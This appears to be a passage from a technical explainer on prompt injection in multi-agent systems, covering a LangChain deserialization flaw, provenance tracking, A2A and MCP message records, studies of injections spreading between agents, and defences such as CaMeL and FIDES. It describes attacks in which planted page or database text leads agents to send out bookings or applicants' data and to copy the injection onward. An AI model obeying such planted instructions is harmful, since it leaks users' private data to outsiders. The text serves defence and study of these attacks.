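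When a strict runtime rejects a call, the model must write it again. If each retry has the same chance of success, a model that follows the format 99% of the time needs an average of only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, attempts per call. This seems much better than guessing what a malformed call meant, at least for tools that send, delete or buy things. For a model such as Qwen2.5-Coder, which always puts its calls in the ordinary text, a strict runtime would need a parser for that exact format, but it wouldn't need to search for anything that resembles JSON.

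These steps don't protect against a call that a model has repeated from elsewhere, because the call would be complete, unambiguous and valid, and the runtime would run it as written.

### Data that became an object in LangChain

Parsing only once doesn't help if the sender's encoding is ambiguous. LangChain, a framework for building agents, had this flaw. Its `dumps` function converts objects, such as the messages in a conversation, to JSON, and its `loads` function converts them back. LangChain marks its own objects by writing them as dictionaries (sets of named fields) with a field called `lc`.

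A user's data can contain a field with the same name. According to *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of flaws in open-source software, `dumps` didn't escape dictionaries with that field. If the data also imitated the rest of the format, `loads` treated it as a LangChain object. An object and an imitation of it produced the same JSON, so the encoding wasn't injective.

The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a fuller advisory on the same flaw, explains that an attacker could make `loads` retrieve secrets from the server's settings, such as the keys to other services. The attacker could also create objects from LangChain's own classes, though not from arbitrary code, with arguments of their choice. The most common route was through extra fields attached to a model's response. A prompt injection can influence those fields, and some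 of LangChain's streaming functions automatically wrote them out and read them back. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it only loaded data it had saved itself.

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of its core package, and disclosed it on 23 December 2025. As LangChain documents, `dumps` now wraps any ordinary dictionary that has an `lc` field, and the reader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. For example, a library might use `lc` for a Library of Congress number:

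| Stage | Data |
|---|---|
| User's data | `{"lc": "QA76"}` |
| Saved by the fixed version | `{"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": "QA76"}}` |
| Loaded again | `{"lc": "QA76"}` |

This is ordinary escaping, and the library keeps its data unchanged. As with backslashes, the method is exact only if the writer also wraps data that already looks like a wrapper. LangChain also made the reader stricter. By default, it no longer retrieves secrets from the server's settings, and it creates only objects on a limited list. GCVE's *GHSA-r399-636x-v7f6* describes the same escaping for the JavaScript version.

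The first fix was incomplete. In May 2026, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) reported that a faulty check for secrets still let some imitations avoid the escaping. Some older functions also loaded conversation data with the widest list of permitted objects. LangChain released further fixes in versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 and began to retire the older functions. LangChain's documentation for *load* now advises developers to treat saved objects as "executable configuration rather than plain text".

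The later flaw could allow forged messages, including system messages, into the stored conversation. A forged system message would be a separate object in the program's memory, with the system role attached. An encoder that keeps reserved tokens out of untrusted text wouldn't stop it, because the chat template would put genuine system markers around the message. According to the advisory, applications are unlikely to be exposed if they first reduce each request to a fixed form, for instance by accepting a user's message only as a plain string.

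## Keeping track of the sender across several components

The forged system message in LangChain had a false role. In a system of several agents, an outsider's instruction can get through even when every role and sender name is correct, because agents rewrite what they read before passing it on.

Provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from, is separate from the text's boundary and its authority. When a model has written the text, the name of the last sender is not enough to establish its provenance, because the model may have copied or paraphrased anything in its input.

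### A summary passed from one agent to another

Suppose a user wants a museum's Sunday opening hours sent to a friend, Priya. Agent A can browse the web and agent B can send email. The museum's page gives the hours, but someone has added a request for assistants to send the visitor's booking to an outside address. Agent A's summary includes both the hours and the request.

| Step | What the record contains | What it lacks |
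|---|---|---|
| The browser tool returns the page to A | Role: tool. Source: the page's address | Who wrote each sentence on the page |
| A writes its summary | Role: assistant. Author: A | The page's address, and which sentences came from it |
| A program sends the summary to B | Sender: A. Receiver: B. A message number | The fact that A had read an outside page |
| B's chat template renders the message | Role: user | A's name, unless the program also writes it into the text |

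This record is accurate, since A did write the summary and the markers around it in B's prompt are genuine. But a request to send out a booking now appears in B's prompt under the role normally used for the person B works for.

A program can keep a better record without understanding a word of the text. Let P(x) be the set of sources that x depends on. If a model writes y after reading x₁ to xₙ, then

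P(y) = {the model} ∪ P(x₁) ∪ … ∪ P(xₙ).

For the summary, the set of sources is therefore A, the user and the museum's page. The rule is pessimistic because it assigns the same set to everything A writes while the page is in its input, including both the opening hours and the planted sentence. A program can't reliably narrow the set by comparing texts, because A may have reworded the sentence. If a system treats any text with an outside source as untrusted, most of what its agents write will soon be untrusted.

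### Another agent in the user's role

Developers often put A's message in the user role because the model's interface has no better role for it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of how well agents cooperate, uses only the system, user and assistant roles because these are the only ones that every provider's chat interface shares. Each agent therefore receives the other's messages in the user role. The system message explains that the user is forwarding them, and a text prefix marks the ones from the other agent.

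*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the agents of a failed system work out which component caused the failure. The program stores each message with the names of the sending and receiving components. Before it calls an agent's model, it selects the messages that this agent sent or received, then converts the agent's own messages to AI messages and its peers' messages to human messages. The model then receives an ordinary conversation with alternating turns.

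This conversion preserves the message boundaries, because each message is still a separate object when the chat template adds its markers. But the role no longer distinguishes one peer from another, or any peer from the protocol's own instructions, which also arrive as human messages. When one agent questions another, the program writes the questioner's name into the prompt as ordinary text. A program can still look up the sender in the stored messages, but the model can identify the sender only from the prompt's text. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues studied how agents assign blame and ran no injection tests, so their results don't show whether this choice makes an attack easier.

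*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), a textbook on building agents, gives a message format with separate fields for the sender, receiver, content, time, message number and purpose, such as "inform" or "request". A function then turns the message into text for the receiving model. It writes a header line with the sender's name, followed by the purpose, the content and any metadata, and leaves out the message number, receiver and time.

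This function doesn't escape the content or mark where it ends. If an application joins several of these texts into one prompt, a message whose content imitates the header can be identical to two messages from different senders, the same problem as with the bare separator. The application can restore the boundary by giving each text its own chat message, but the sender's name would still reach the model as ordinary text. Roitman lists injections that cascade from agent to agent as a risk but reports no attack on this format.

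### What MCP and A2A record about a sender

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, standardises requests between agents that different organisations may run. Each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes what it can do. Each A2A message has its own identifier and a role, which is either "user" for the side that asks or "agent" for the side that answers. An agent that delegates work therefore has the role "user", even if no person asked for the work.

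MCP records less about senders. Each request has an identifier that the reply repeats, so a program can match the two when several requests are in progress. The identifier doesn't show who wrote any web page included in the reply.

Neither protocol has a standard field for the sources that a piece of content depends on. Both allow extra metadata, so two applications could agree to put a provenance record there. Programs usually identify the other end of the connection through ordinary web login and encryption, outside the message itself. The application must then decide which chat role to give the incoming text and what the other agent may ask for.

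The descriptions that agents and tools publish about themselves are also outside text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists attacks that use MCP or A2A to deliver malicious tool specifications. An application normally shows tool specifications to its model so that the model can choose a tool.

Some systems put the sender in the message. *Planet as a Brain* (2025), which proposes a network of agent servers, gives an example request with fields for the sender and recipient, separate from the role of the message inside it. *AgentScope 1.0* (2025), a framework for building agents, also keeps a sender's name separate from its role. In both, the sender field contains whatever the sending program wrote, so a receiver that needs to rely on it has to verify it.

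### What a signature proves

A message authentication code lets a program verify the sender. A and B share a secret key k. For a message m, A's program computes a short tag t = MAC(k, m) and sends m and t together. B's program recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Someone without k has practically no chance of producing a valid tag for a new or altered message.

A digital signature does the same job with two keys. A signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A signature is useful when a third party needs proof that A sent the message, because B also has the shared key and could have made the tag itself.

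The tag should cover the sender, the receiver, the time and the message number as well as the content, and B's program should reject any message whose number it has already received. Otherwise an attacker who has recorded a valid message could send it again, or send it to a different agent that has the same key.

If the check passes, it shows that someone with A's key signed exactly these bytes. In the museum example, A's program signs the summary with the planted sentence in it, so the signature is valid. But the signature doesn't show where A got the sentence, or whether A may order B to send out a booking. Telling B's model that the signature is valid might even make an attack more likely to work, by making an outsider's words seem as trustworthy as A's.

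Signatures help programs that apply rules to each sender. B's program could accept opening hours from A but refuse any request from A to send a booking. A's program could also sign the set P(summary) together with the summary, so that no program along the way can remove the museum's page from the set without being detected.

### How far injected instructions travel

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six agents against an attacker who controlled some of the content the agents processed but none of the agents themselves. Injections through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, and injections through messages between agents 31%. Cascading attacks, in which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail, succeeded 28% of the time. Direct injection by the user had the lowest rate, 19%. These are averages over different attacks on one system, so the gap between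 43% and 31% doesn't show that messages between agents are safer in general.

In a much smaller test, *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) had less success attacking a main agent that coordinated others over A2A. Two prompts each failed in all five trials, but repeating one of them up to 15 times worked in three of five trials. Five failures are weak evidence of safety, since an attack that works 45% of the time would fail all five trials about 5% of the time.

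In other experiments, the injected text was also written to make each agent pass it on. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), simulated agents talked to one another and stored what they heard. A model scored the importance of each memory to decide which ones the agents would recall. The injected text soon stopped spreading unless it also manipulated this score. When it did, GPT-4o gave it the top score of 10 every time, and GPT-3.5 gave it 9.84 on average.

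*Mind Viruses* (2026) sets a stricter test of infection. Its agents lose their conversation between sessions and keep only their files. A judge model counts an agent as infected only if its files contain both the idea and directives likely to make the agent spread it after restarting, so repeating the text once doesn't count.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected one another through shared documents. The larger runs had 30 agents and began with three infected documents. Agents infected early infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, so the infection spread until few uninfected agents remained. With GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it reached nearly every agent, while GPT-5.6 Luna always left some uninfected. More than half of the infected agents infected no others, and 20% of them caused 69% of the transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read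 agent in their run, so a developer who can protect only a few agents should probably start with the most widely read ones.

The agents often kept the attacker's goal but reworded the instruction telling agents to spread it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection rate was 0.98 counting only the goal and 0.71 counting the full infection. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss many of these copies, and any forged marker may be gone after the first agent rewrites the text.

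### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, doesn't need the model to see a boundary at all. The model that chooses the actions never reads outside text. The system works in four steps:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
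2. An interpreter runs the program and stores every tool result in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the program needs a fact from some text, it calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values in it against the developer's security policies.

For these checks, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, each value has tags that record its sources and who may read it.

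If a single CaMeL agent did the museum task, its program would fetch the page, use the quarantined model to extract the Sunday hours, and email them to Priya. The quarantined model would receive the planted sentence, but the program has no step that sends a booking, and the sentence can't add one. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. It doesn't protect the answer, so the sentence could still cause Priya to receive the wrong hours. Policies can limit some of this damage, for example by blocking private data from being sent to anyone not permitted to read it.

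CaMeL leaves the model unchanged, so a company can use it with a model it can't retrain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) counts this as a strength but warns that some features of Python, such as its handling of types and errors, make strong guarantees about information flow hard to prove.

### Three CaMeL agents in a row

The guarantee for one agent doesn't carry over to several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system from a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. They asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database also contained an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

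The attack did not change the plans of the coordinator or the database agent, because the instruction existed only inside their variables. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as its user's request, so when its planning model read the planted instruction, it added a step to its plan and sent the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

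They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose an agent can read an untrusted source. If it can call a second agent, some user request will lead it to put content from that source into the second agent's instructions. If another agent calls it, it can return the content, and the caller can put this into the instructions for its next call. The proof assumes only that the agents are flexible enough to accept such requests, as useful agents normally are.

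The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a message and a set of variables. For example, the message might be "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content", with the recipient and the content in variables. The interpreter is meant to block any message that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their tags when passed between agents, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees them. The split resembles a parameterised SQL query, and in both cases a program enforces it.

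The researchers tested this by dividing AgentDojo's tools among two to four agents under a coordinator. The table gives attack success rates over 949 cases for each model and setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
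| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack on individual CaMeL agents relied on boundary laundering. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so the 0.2% doesn't show what an attacker targeting that weakness could achieve.

Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the same five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points across all five models and 0.85 for those two. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's task performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent, which looks too optimistic for systems like these. Developers also have to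 document the exact form of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to handle results that it will never see.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without CaMeL, so a developer using that model could justify the loss only by pointing to attacks outside the benchmark. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded against all of them, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model.

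The current code for multi-CaMeL may also fall short of the design. Suppose a program sets a variable to "Monday" and changes it to "Tuesday" only if a web page mentions a holiday. If the page doesn't, the variable stays "Monday" and its tags don't include the page, even though its value depended on the page's content. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that their interpreter inherits this gap from CaMeL's.

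### Labels on a planner that works step by step

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design in which the planning model chooses one action at a time and can react to what it learns. Every piece of data has a label for how far to trust it and a label for who may read it. When the system combines data, the result gets labels at least as strict as those of each source. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chen may read another, only Ben may read text based on both.

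FIDES hides a tool result in a variable if showing it would change the label of the planning model's conversation. The planning model can then query a quarantined model about the hidden text, and FIDES restricts the answer to a fixed form. A program compares the labels with a security policy before any consequential action. For example, the policy might forbid email to outside addresses once the conversation contains untrusted text.

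FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies, but attacks got through when it only hid data in variables. With policies in force, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. This is probably because the first outside text makes a basic planner's whole conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks many of its later actions. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, the added complexity of hiding data reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

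### When outside data has to choose the next step

The main objection to these designs is that an agent sometimes can't choose an action until it has read the data. Costa and colleagues define such tasks formally. For each possible state d of the data, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

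⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Adding a fixed reminder to a calendar passes this test. Their example of a failing task is a request to complete everything due today in a to-do app, since one entry may call for a booking and another for a payment.

This was also the main weakness in the AssetOpsBench and AgentDojo tests of CaMeL. Most failures on ordinary tasks happened because the planning model committed to a plan before any component had read the data. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones instead. The requesting agent used the wrong data because its plan had no step for checking it.

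One reply is to plan for every likely situation in advance. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model writes a plan with many branches, and quarantined models describe the screen and answer prepared questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

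An attacker who can't add a step to an agent's plan may still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie banner, which the agent clicked, landing on the attacker's site. The click was a legitimate step in the plan. Security policies help little here because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) instead limits which operations an agent may perform on a site. It leaves open how a planning model that can't see the screen should recover from a situation its plan didn't cover.

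The other approach is to let the planning model read the data and then restrict what it may do. In FIDES, the model could open the to-do list, after which its conversation would count as untrusted and a policy could require the user's approval for any payment. The agent could then handle entries that nobody had predicted. But an entry that an outsider added to a shared list could influence the planning model directly, and only the actions the policy covers would be safe. The policy also couldn't distinguish that entry from the user's own unless the app had recorded who added each one.
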